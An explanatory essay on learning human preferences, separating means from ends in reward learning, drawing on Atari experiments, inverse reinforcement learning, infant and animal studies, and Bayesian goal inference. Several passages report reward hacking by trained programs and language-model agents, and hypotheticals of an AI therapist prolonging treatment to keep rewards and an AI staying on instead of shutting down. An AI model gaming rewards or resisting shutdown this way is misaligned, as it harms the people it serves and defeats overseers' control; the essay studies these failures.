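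If the learned reward consists entirely of value, as it can when people compare single steps, the program falls into the trap in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing. The goal must be worth more than 1 to justify passing through the instrumental state. With a 0.01 chance of leaving the common state, the program fails whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

The exact advantage would cause no trouble here. Staying in the instrumental state for a step forgoes the average reward of 0.97 and loses another 1, so staying has an advantage of −1.97, while moving on has an advantage of 0.

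Marklund and colleagues pick out two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing either property in the example removes the problem. If the agent could always leave the common state at the first attempt, it would reach the goal every third step, and only a learned reward above 50 would keep it in the instrumental state. A learned reward of 5 would also do no harm if the agent could not stay in the instrumental state, because it would pass through on its way to the goal. Ana's move has both properties, since people rarely move house but can keep a hallway full of boxes for months.

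The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in a broad range of other environments but leave the proof to future work. Their definition of conflation also requires the learned reward function to be an exact mixture of reward and value, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

### Cases from games and language models

The best-known cases of a learned reward harming a program's performance come from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs on nine games, using rewards learned from choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In one experiment, they froze the reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new programs from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs' game scores fell sharply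 while their learned reward kept rising, and they did much worse than the originals.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from the experiment in which the program climbs the ladder and stays at the top. The learned reward is high as it climbs, and nothing prevents it from staying, whereas finishing the level would end the rewards. In Private Eye, the program walks back and forth beneath a window where a suspect is hiding, instead of jumping to catch him. Sometimes it jumps and misses. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a different error, in which the program is rewarded for nearly catching him.

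These cases show that a program can get stuck pursuing a means, but they are weaker evidence that the reward for that means came from human foresight. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) attributes the ladder case to people's choices. In most of the Atari experiments, though, the choices came from a program with no foresight, which compared the true game rewards within each clip, and the frozen reward functions seem to come from those experiments. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. The learned reward matched the game's well over long stretches but less well over short ones, and a program can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. The ladder may have earned reward because it often appeared shortly before something that scored.

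The runs with human labels are more informative, because the people comparing clips rewarded means even though Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcomes they could see. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points, and the program learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which did not lower the score, and the program became passive. They also preferred clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This might have helped it find its way, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the program repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

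Human foresight helped in one game, Beamrider, where human choices led to better play than artificial ones. The researchers think this was probably because people had unintentionally shaped the reward. Each human-labelled set-up was run only once, and people mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs, which partly explains the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge.

Continued feedback offered some protection. When people or the artificial labeller kept comparing new clips during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw performance drop temporarily in some runs but found no lasting exploitation. Once a program started to loop, its loops appeared in the clips, and the new choices corrected the learned reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, a 2016 post about a boat-racing game, suggests that a very small amount of feedback might have prevented a similar failure. The game rewarded hitting targets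 along the course, and the boat circled to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. Nobody had to infer that reward from choices, so the boat and the bicycle show what happens when a means is rewarded, but not how a learner comes to reward it.

More recent examples involve language models, which some developers train to reason by scoring each step as well as the final answer. The steps are a means to the answer, but if training adds up their scores, a long chain of plausible steps can score higher than a short correct one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports research that identified adding up the scores as a primary cause of models exploiting them. In the same research, using the lowest of the scores still to come instead of their sum greatly reduced the problem. If each step scores 0.9, five steps add up to 4.5 and twenty to 18, but the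 lowest score is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing from the extra steps.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to the software that controls how a language model works as an agent. It proves that this shaping preserves the best policies, whereas rewards for particular patterns of actions can change them. In its experiments, the designers avoided that risk by rewarding only the quality of the finished task. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" by research agents, which use tools such as search engines to gather information. These agents can influence the sources that determine their reward. This clearly exploits the reward, but it needn't involve anyone mistaking a means for an end.

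Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, using choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, the AI might never ask for more than a minute, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. A company that noticed this could correct it, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

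In the other example, a person wants an AI system to shut down. A learned reward that includes value would credit the system for each step towards shutting down, so it might stay on to keep taking such steps. The more familiar argument is that a system would stay on because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. Here the system would stay on because of a reward meant to lead to shutdown.

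### After the move

A learned reward can be harmless during training and still fail when circumstances change. The one-day learner's reward of 3 for collecting boxes failed this way once Ana had moved. Exact advantages can too. Suppose her assistant learns them perfectly, but only from evenings before the move, and assigns them to collecting and resting wherever she lives. They lead to the right decision every time while she is packing.

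In the new home, the assistant still scores collecting boxes 3 points higher than resting, although the true advantages are now −1 for collecting and 0 for resting. If it had learned the true rewards (−1 for carrying a box and 20 for the new home), it could have worked out that collecting more boxes would be pointless. Knox and colleagues mention this as one reason to learn a reward function instead of relying on advantages, since rewards may carry over better when the consequences of actions change.

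This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, which holds however actions lead from one state to the next, because their extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. An assistant with the true rewards and a potential of 4 per box would gain 3.6 for bringing one into the new home, then lose it all through daily penalties. If it took all those penalties into account, it would leave the boxes alone, even though the potential greatly overstates what they are now worth. The learned advantage has no such correction, because it is a single number for each action and already includes the consequences the action used to have.

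*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) distinguishes potential-based shaping, which always preserves the best policies, from other changes to the reward that happen to preserve them in a given task. A designer who tests a learned reward only in the task where it was learned can't tell which kind of change it contains.

New circumstances can also make a mostly harmless mistake harmful. Suppose the assistant earns reward for every day that boxes are in Ana's hallway. In her old home, the mistake did little harm because she had already booked a removal van, which would empty the hallway on a fixed date whatever the assistant did. In her new home no van is coming, so the assistant can earn the same reward every day for as long as the boxes stay.

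## Telling means from ends by changing the situation

Ana spends her evenings before the move collecting boxes. She may need them, or she may like them. If both explanations give a 0.95 probability that she collects boxes on a given evening, watching her do so on a thousand more evenings won't favour either. An observer can learn more from one evening after the sale of her new home falls through than from all of those, because someone who wanted boxes only for the move would no longer have a use for them.

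Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in one fixed environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of this ambiguity. First, a reward function that gives every state the same number makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Second, in tasks that never end, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same number to each changes the units but doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Third, two reward functions can differ in substance but lead to the same behaviour in the one environment the learner observes. Observing behaviour in a second environment can then show which of the two fits.

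Their illustration is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Some of these paths run through another square, y. Perhaps only x gives a reward and y happens to be on the way, or perhaps y gives a smaller reward of its own and the agent chooses paths through y whenever they are no longer than the others. The agent's route is the same in both cases. Ana's boxes are like y because they too are on the way to something she wants.

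This ambiguity remains even when the machine works on the task alongside the person. In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine act in the same environment, and the person can help clear up the machine's uncertainty about the rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that cooperative IRL still involves only one task, so the problem remains, and suggests combining it with observations from several tasks.

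Rohin Shah remarked of the essay by Steinhardt and Evans that short records would not matter to a learner that had a person's entire policy. This makes sense because Ana's policy would include what she does in states she never reaches, such as an evening when the removal firm had just promised to bring its own crates. But the policy can cover only states that the designer has thought to distinguish. If the state consists of the number of boxes and the days left until the move, the policy has no entry for a cancelled move. Amin and Singh assume for most of their analysis that the learner sees the complete policy in each environment, and even then a range of reward functions can fit what it sees in a single environment.

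### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh propose letting the learner choose the environments. They first consider an experimenter who can set the probability that any action leads from any state to any other. This experimenter can find an agent's rewards in two stages.

In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay or switch to the partner state. If the agent stays in one state and leaves the other, the first has at least as high a reward. One experiment can test all the pairs and eliminate half the candidates for the best state. The experimenter can find the best of 100 states in seven experiments and the worst in seven more.

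In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and permanently to the best state with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers α if the agent refuses. Each experiment halves the range in which the agent's point of indifference can lie.

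In an earlier example, Ana's rewards were 0 for an evening on the sofa, −1 for a hallway full of boxes and 20 for the new home. From the sofa, she would be indifferent to the gamble when:

α × (−1) + (1 − α) × 20 = 0, so α = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

On a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best), the sofa therefore scores 1 − α, or about 0.05. The hallway scores 0, so this learner correctly ranks the boxes as the least pleasant of the three.

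The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 21 experiments are enough.

The design also means that the learner doesn't need to know the agent's planning horizon or discount factor. Whichever state the agent ends up in lasts forever, so no state, such as a hallway full of boxes, can be a means to another. A patient agent would therefore make the same choices as an impatient one.

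This result assumes that the agent always chooses a best action, and that its rewards depend only on the state and stay the same across experiments. Ana's choices are noisy, her tastes may change, and nobody can make a full hallway last forever. Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic for a learner to influence an environment so freely.

They therefore also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments, such as one who can only add walls to a maze. Their algorithm picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, observes the agent, and repeats. They prove that it needs more experiments than the best possible method by only a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Of the many learners they tried that were limited to one maze, even the best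 had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

With walls alone, the discount factor matters again. Suppose the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. It gives up x to arrive 7 steps sooner, so if it stays at whichever square it reaches, the reward at y must be at least β⁷ times the reward at x, which is 21 per cent if β is 0.8 and 48 per cent if β is 0.9. A learner with the wrong discount factor would still find that y has some reward of its own, but it would misjudge how much.

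### Four changes to Ana's situation

Ana's assistant can't change her environment, but parts of it may change anyway. On the earlier numbers, if she collects boxes only because they help, she will collect them with probability 0.27 once they stop helping, since only her mild dislike of carrying them remains. If she likes boxes for their own sake, at 3 points an evening, she will keep collecting them with probability 0.95.

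| What changes | Boxes were a means to the move | She likes boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The sale falls through and she stays in her flat | Collects with probability 0.27 | Collects with probability 0.95 |
| The move is over | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| The removal firm will take only plastic crates | 0.27, and she looks for crates | 0.95, whether or not she also gets crates |
| The firm offers to bring its own boxes and pack for her | Accepts, then 0.27 | 0.95, whatever she decides about the offer |

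The probabilities are the same in every row, but each change rules out different explanations. After the move, Ana lives somewhere else, so a learner could suppose that she liked having boxes only in her old flat. If the sale falls through, she has the same hallway and the same free evenings, so that explanation is much harder to defend. But the cancellation doesn't show what the boxes were for, since other plans may have depended on the sale. The rule about crates is more informative about their purpose, because the move goes ahead and only the usefulness of boxes changes. If she switches to crates, she evidently wanted something to pack in.

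Ana's response to the offer of packing also depends on whether she enjoys the preparations. Someone who likes wrapping glasses in newspaper may turn the firm down even if she doesn't care about the boxes themselves. For an assistant, the offer is probably the best of the four tests, because it takes little effort to make and is useful to Ana if the boxes were a means.

One observation can be strong evidence. If Ana leaves the boxes alone on the first evening after the cancellation, the likelihood ratio is:

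P(refuses | means) / P(refuses | likes boxes) = 0.73 / 0.047 ≈ 15

Suppose the assistant had started out 90 per cent sure that she liked boxes. After one refusal, it would put the probability that they were a means at 63 per cent, and after two refusals at 96 per cent. Seeing her take a box instead would favour the hypothesis that she likes them by only about 3.5 to 1, because her choices are noisy and someone who mildly dislikes carrying boxes will still sometimes bring one home.

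Watching her over several evenings can also show how much she likes boxes. When collecting no longer affects the future, the log odds that she collects equal the immediate reward of collecting minus that of resting. If she collects on 73 per cent of these evenings, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. So of the 3 points by which she used to prefer collecting, 1 came from enjoying it and 2 from its usefulness.

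All of this assumes that Ana knows about the change. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work, perhaps because they wrongly believe it works, picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Only someone with the false belief would stop on learning that the drug is useless. In the same way, if there is an even chance that Ana hasn't heard about the sale, she will collect with probability 0.61 even if boxes were only a means. Taking a box then favours the view that she likes boxes for themselves by only 1.6 to 1, while refusing one still favours the view that they were a means by 8 to 1.

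The learner also has to make its prediction in advance, since a flexible one-day learner could fit any result afterwards.

### Infants, cloths and toys

Psychologists use similar tests to find out what infants understand about other people's goals. *Shifting goals* (Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by Sommerville and Woodward (2005). Infants repeatedly watched a woman pull a cloth towards her until the toy at its far edge was within reach, and then pick up the toy. A second cloth with a different toy lay beside the first. The researchers then swapped the toys. In some trials the woman took hold of the same cloth, which now held the other toy. In the rest she took hold of the other cloth, which now held the toy she had picked up earlier.

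Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the woman reached for the old cloth with the new toy on it, so they seem to have understood that she had been pulling the cloth to get the toy. Ten-month-olds, as a group, showed no consistent pattern.

A control condition ruled out the possibility that infants were responding only to the order of the two actions. This time the toy lay beside the cloth instead of on it. The woman still pulled the cloth and then picked up the toy, but pulling no longer brought the toy any closer. Twelve-month-olds who saw this did not treat her grasp of the cloth as aimed at the toy, so they were evidently sensitive to whether the first action helped with the second. A preference learner needs the same sensitivity, because Ana both collects boxes and watches television before she moves, but only the boxes help her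 move.

Ten-month-olds who were better at pulling cloths to get toys paid more attention to the woman's connection with the toy, while less skilled infants paid more attention to her connection with the cloth. To test whether practice causes this difference, Gerson and colleagues gave 48 eight-month-olds 13 chances to retrieve a toy by pulling a cloth, five of them after a demonstration. The infants averaged about six well-planned attempts, in which they kept their eyes on the toy, pulled the cloth in one movement and then took the toy.

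They then watched the woman. Infants' success in training was related to whether they treated her action as aimed at the cloth or at the toy. A second experiment suggested that this happened only when infants pulled the cloths themselves, not when they watched someone else do it. Another thirty infants started the first experiment but were excluded from its results, mostly because they became upset or the experimenter made a mistake. This exclusion rate is typical for such studies.

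Twelve-month-olds also expect others to take shortcuts. In another experiment, they watched a shape go around a barrier to reach a second shape. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the first shape repeated its detour than if it went straight across.

Infants who mistake a means for an end also judge helpfulness differently. In a puppet show, a bear tried and failed to open a box with a toy in it. Two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid, and each time the bear took the toy. A pair of hands then swapped that toy with one in another box. One rabbit opened the original box, and the other opened the box that now held the bear's toy. When experimenters held out the two rabbits, 21 of 24 toddlers aged 15 months reached for the one that had opened the box with the bear's toy. Of 24 infants aged eight months, 20 reached for the one that had opened the original box and so had made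 the same mistake as Ana's assistant.

Eight-month-olds did better when they could see the goal directly. In a later version, 16 infants first watched the bear take the toy from a box that was already open. After the swap, they looked for an average of 12.3 seconds at the rabbit that gave access to the toy and 8.7 seconds at the other rabbit. The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because the second took place over video calls and measured looking instead of reaching. But the result suggests that a few records in which somebody simply gets what they want could help a learner interpret many records of preparation.

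These experiments test only one step in the chain of reasons. They show that infants can connect the cloth with the toy, but the woman may have wanted the toy for some further purpose, such as giving it to a child.

### Does the rat still press the lever?

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless to the rat, either by pairing it with something that makes the rat ill or by letting the rat eat its fill. They bring back the lever and count how often the rat presses it, usually without delivering any food, so that the rat can't learn from the new results. A rat that presses in order to get the food should now press less.

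*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises Adams's classic experiments from the early 1980s, in which devaluing the food reduced rats' lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. Psychologists usually conclude that the heavily trained rats have formed a habit, in which a situation triggers an action whether or not the animal still wants the result. Judged by the test for Ana, these rats would seem to like pressing levers for its own sake.

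In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had learned to associate the food with nausea went on pressing the lever as much as rats that still liked it. They visited the food tray less often, though, so the food had clearly lost its appeal. When the lever started to deliver food again, rats given harmless saline pressed less, so experience of the outcome could correct the habit. Rats given a drug that blocks certain dopamine receptors kept pressing even then.

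The amount of practice is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017), rats trained for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 in each group. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less after eating their fill of the food they had been working for, so long practice can't explain the insensitivity after 2 days. The signal that starts each attempt seems to matter too. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial. Thirteen rats responded to devaluation after one training session but soon stopped doing so.

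### Habits are harder to find in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who pressed keys for snacks behaved much like Adams's rats. After one day of training, they pressed less for a snack they had eaten until they were sick of it, but after three days they kept pressing for it. Three later studies failed to reproduce this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by one of the groups involved, describes five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory. In one of them, people learned an action that prevented a shock. Extensive training made them respond more in general, but they remained sensitive to whether the shock was still a threat.

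In the other two groups' studies, most participants barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill, however long they had trained. The groups concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snacks because they could save them for later. Some may have kept going because they thought a higher total would count as a better performance, and others because they were bored.

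Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their payment. The students then saw a message that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Both groups pressed much less for that one, and the extra training made no significant difference. A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, and the students with less training were more likely to be among the 36.

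Those 36 also rated the devalued picture higher than the others did. Some of them had probably misunderstood the message and were still pursuing a goal, though a mistaken one. Across all the students, a larger difference in ratings between the two pictures went with a larger change in behaviour (r = 0.32). The corresponding correlations in the two earlier studies were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest and come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, so they do not rule out other causes. They still weaken the claim that most people in the earlier studies were acting out of habit.

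The snacks case is a warning for anyone who tests Ana. She might still collect boxes after the sale falls through because she expects to find another home by spring, or because her sister is moving. An assistant needs to check that the boxes are no longer useful to her before it attributes her collecting to habit or a love of boxes.

### Habits and cravings

Suppose that a month later Ana has given up on moving and nobody she knows needs boxes, but she still brings them home. She may be acting out of habit, have a craving she would rather be without, or have come to like boxes. An assistant should order more boxes only in the last case.

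Habits make it unclear which actions count as evidence of what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values may depend on mental processes that the video doesn't show. A learner that uses a standard program to label actions assumes an answer without examining it. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords and having to reset them. A learner without a good model of forgetting might infer that the person's goal was to reset passwords.

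A change of surroundings can expose a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* reports evidence of habits in rats that persisted after the reward was devalued and were specific to one signal. If Ana picks up boxes because she passes the shop at six every evening, she should mostly stop when roadworks send her home another way, whereas if she likes boxes, she will make a detour. Changing how long people have to respond can also expose a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on habits when they had to respond very quickly, while the same people pursued their goals when they had longer to prepare.

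Addiction is hard to classify as either habit or goal-directed behaviour. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had already had access to alcohol pressed less for it than rats given sugar water, even after at least 100 training sessions. This suggests that, on average, the rats were still pressing to get alcohol, although individuals varied. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that cocaine made rats more prone to habits, but the lever in that experiment delivered food pellets. A drug can apparently become a strongly desired outcome and also make an animal's other behaviour less flexible.

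If someone wants a drug for its own sake, removing its other uses won't reveal the problem. Asking whether they would choose to stop wanting it is more informative. The table gives the typical predictions for Ana, though real cases will be less tidy.

| Test | Habit | Unwelcome craving | New liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her way home no longer passes the shop | Mostly stops | Makes a detour | Makes a detour |
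| She has time to think before each choice | Often stops | May continue | Continues |
| She can get rid of the urge easily, and believes this will work | Accepts, or hardly cares | Accepts | Declines |

The last test depends on what the person believes. A smoker might refuse even a reliable treatment because he is in denial about the harm or convinced that he would relapse, rather than because he values smoking. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to change his beliefs first, perhaps by persuading him to try a month without cigarettes, and then ask him again. If he still wanted to go back to smoking, that would be better evidence that he values it, though not conclusive, because a month may be too short for the craving to fade.

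### Means that have become ends

People can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally worth only what it can buy, yet many people come to desire it for itself, sometimes more strongly than anything they could spend it on. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport generalised the idea under the name functional autonomy, meaning that a motive can outlive the purpose it first served. One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and now longs for the sea, although he no longer needs the wages.

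The sailor's desire to sail would pass every test for a terminal goal. He would sail without pay, travel to the coast for the chance to do it, and turn down a cure for his longing. A learner that classified sailing as something he values for its own sake would be right, even though he first did it as a job. Someone choosing a present for him needs to know what he wants now, though what he wanted at twenty may explain how he came to love the sea.

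The timing of experiments matters while such a change is under way. Amin and Singh combine the results of several experiments, assuming that the rewards stay fixed. If the sailor took the job for the wages at twenty but would have done it for nothing at forty, there may be no single reward function that fits observations from both ages. A learner could mistake this mismatch for noise. It would do better to repeat the test after some years and allow for a different result.

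Money is also hard to classify because it serves many purposes. If someone is saving for a holiday and the holiday falls through, they will probably go on saving, because the money could also pay for a new roof or an earlier retirement. Each test removes only one purpose, so anything that serves many will keep looking like an end. Telling a miser from a careful saver would take a change as drastic as the currency becoming worthless. The saver would then have no use for the banknotes, but the miser might still want to keep them.

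In some cases, more testing won't give a clean answer because the distinction is blurred. Mill thought that money could become part of a person's happiness as well as a means to it. Savings can make someone feel safe now, even if they never spend them, but the feeling depends on believing that the money would buy food and shelter if they needed it. Ana may feel something similar when she looks at a hallway full of boxes and thinks that she will be ready in time. Her relief is an immediate reward, so a learner that infers she takes some pleasure in the boxes isn't entirely wrong. But the pleasure would disappear as soon as she heard that the sale had fallen through.

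## Learners that infer the plan behind the actions

Ana's assistant may have to decide what to order before her situation changes. Until then, it can compare explanations of her behaviour by how common each is and how well each fits what else it has observed about her.

Suppose it considers two explanations: Ana is moving house, or she likes boxes. Before seeing her collect any, it judges that a move is 50 times likelier, because many people move and few collect boxes for pleasure. Under either explanation, she collects boxes on a given evening with probability 0.95. After four such evenings, Bayes' rule gives:

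odds of moving against liking boxes = 50 × (0.95 / 0.95)⁴ = 50 to 1

The odds are the same as at the start. Then the assistant finds an e-mail confirming that Ana has booked a van. If such a booking is 100 times more likely for someone who is moving than for someone who isn't, the odds rise to 5,000 to 1.

When the observation window is short, the assistant therefore depends on its prior and on side evidence such as the van. A designer who prefers simple explanations might have set the prior at 50 to 1 in favour of liking boxes. Four evenings wouldn't correct this, and even the van would bring the odds only to 2 to 1 in favour of the move. An assistant that had never considered a move would keep believing that she likes boxes, no matter what emails she received.

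The assistant should also count each piece of evidence only once. A reminder about the van follows from the booking whether or not Ana is moving, so multiplying by 100 again would make the assistant far too sure.

### Scoring goals and the stops on the way

The probability of 0.95 for someone who is moving came from knowing how useful boxes are for a move. For an unfamiliar plan, a learner has to calculate such probabilities itself. In inverse planning, the learner works out what someone with each candidate goal would probably do and compares this with what the person did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people judge goals in a similar way in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

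The participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were asked to imagine it as an intelligent alien. In the model, every step carries a penalty until the alien reaches its goal, and the softmax rule makes routes with a lower total penalty more likely. The probability of a path under a given goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the goal's score is this product times the goal's prior probability.

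A short cut that the alien ignores can count as evidence against the goal it leads to. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a quicker way to one of three marked goals. When the alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated that goal as less likely, and the model also gave it a lower probability.

Intermediate stops make scoring harder, because a long enough list of stops can explain any path. Bayesian scoring therefore gives plans with stops a lower prior. Baker and colleagues use a walk home from work as an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one coworker in a hundred regularly stops at the post office in the evening. On any given evening, someone who does so passes it with probability 0.9, and anyone else passes it with probability 0.05. Each time a coworker passes it, the odds that she is going there on purpose rise by a factor of 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and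 rise to about 1 to 5.5 after one evening, 3.3 to 1 after two, and 59 to 1 after three. A longer detour would be stronger evidence, because it is less likely to happen by chance.

Baker and colleagues compared three planning models with a rule of thumb based only on the alien's latest move. The table shows how closely each correlated with people's judgements in three tasks, which had 16, 16 and 23 participants.

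| Model | Guessing the goal during the walk | Guessing an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model with stops did best only when people had seen several of the alien's walks and had to predict a new one. In the other tasks, people seemed to assume that the alien sometimes changed its mind. That assumption would mislead a learner watching Ana. If the learner assumes that goals can change at any time, it can conclude that she loved boxes all week and lost interest on the day she stopped.

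The route-prediction task also included a case similar to Ana's. In some mazes, the shortest way to the alien's goal led over the top of a wall, so the alien always crossed the square just above it. Neither the participants nor the model concluded that the alien wanted to visit that square. Both did conclude this when the alien took an obvious detour through the same square. Ana's boxes likewise need no separate explanation as long as her move accounts for them, but it would not account for 300 boxes if she had a two-room flat.

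A stop in this model needn't be a means to the final goal, though. The colleague posts a letter on her way home, but posting it doesn't get her home. The model can detect that she meant to stop, but not whether stopping served her final goal. To work that out, a learner also has to know what the stop makes possible, as the infants did when they saw that pulling the cloth brought the toy closer.

### Plans that go wrong

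The aliens in these models know the best route from the start and stray from it only because of some noise in each step. Real people plan a little, act, and plan again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built this into the learner's model of the agent in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). The modelled agent searches ahead a limited amount, heads for a promising point it has found, then searches again.

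The learner keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every observed move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

One test used a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems, one of which the agent wanted. The keys were useful only for reaching the gem. In one path, the agent picked up a key and later had to go back for another that it needed to reach the blue gem. Eight people guessed the goal while watching ten paths, and the method's probabilities correlated with their guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of Bayesian IRL. On that path, Bayesian IRL kept giving the yellow gem a high probability even after the agent turned back, because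 it assumes random noise in every action, which makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo what it has just done.

The method can also recognise an agent's goal even when the agent has made it unreachable, for example by using up a key too early. This matters for people like Ana's neighbour Ben, who wants to move but rarely thinks past the weekend. If he has packed only half his belongings by moving day, the learner can attribute this to poor planning instead of a lack of interest in moving.

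However, the method treats every goal on its list as final, so it infers that a gem is the final goal even if the agent only wants to sell it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the need for a finite list, and suggest representing goals and plans as programs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a step in that direction with a robot that infers small programs, including subgoals and their order, from a few demonstrations.

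### Goals that are not on the list

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that generates possible goals as it watches an agent act. In the experiment, 100 people watched an animated agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which word it was spelling. Depending on the round, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The learner completes the partial words it sees, then uses inverse planning to drop any word that would make the moves so far irrational. For example, a stack that reads "ink" suggests "pink", but "pink" becomes unlikely if the agent then puts a T on top of the P.

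This model matched people's guesses slightly better than an exact calculation over every possible word, partly because it made some of the same mistakes. In some rounds, the opening moves suggested one word but were preparation for another. After one such opening, both people and the model gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom". The assistant makes a similar mistake if it settles on the goal that Ana's latest actions most readily suggest.

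Language models can propose goals in less orderly settings because they are trained on text in which people often explain why they do things. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) used one to help a robot cook with a person in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The person expresses a vague wish, such as a quick Italian dinner, and starts cooking. The model lists dishes that fit the wish and the person's actions so far, scores them, and revises the list as the cooking continues.

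The experiment consisted of 967 simulated sessions, each with one of 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. Without asking questions, the robot ranked the right recipe first 57.5 per cent of the time, barely better than a method that relied on conversation alone (56.7 per cent). But it made only 4.9 mistakes per session, compared with 13.4 for the other method, and the right recipe was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time. The robot could therefore be quite helpful before it had narrowed those three guesses to one.

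Language models can also do other parts of the inference. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and the system compares these predictions with what the person does. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to propose what someone might believe and want, and to estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

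*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, given a single uninformative action, assigned every candidate goal the same likelihood. This would be right for Ana's four evenings, as long as the learner still applied its prior of 50 to 1.

If a language model lists possible goals for someone who collects boxes and tape, the list will almost certainly include moving house. It might not include the possibility that Ana is building a cardboard castle for her daughter's school play, so the learner should reserve some probability for goals that aren't on the list.

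### Fitting reward and value separately

Learners that use choices between clips can also separate means from ends by fitting two functions instead of one. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which includes the value they expect from its last state. Their learner estimates a reward for each action in each state and a separate value for each state, fitting both together to best predict people's choices. Only the rewards then serve as the assistant's goal.

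On one of her urgent evenings, Ana prefers a clip of collecting boxes to a clip of resting by 3, which is the sum of −1 in reward for the carrying and 4 in value for the fuller hallway. This comparison alone can't separate reward from value, because a reward difference of 3 with no difference in value would explain it equally well.

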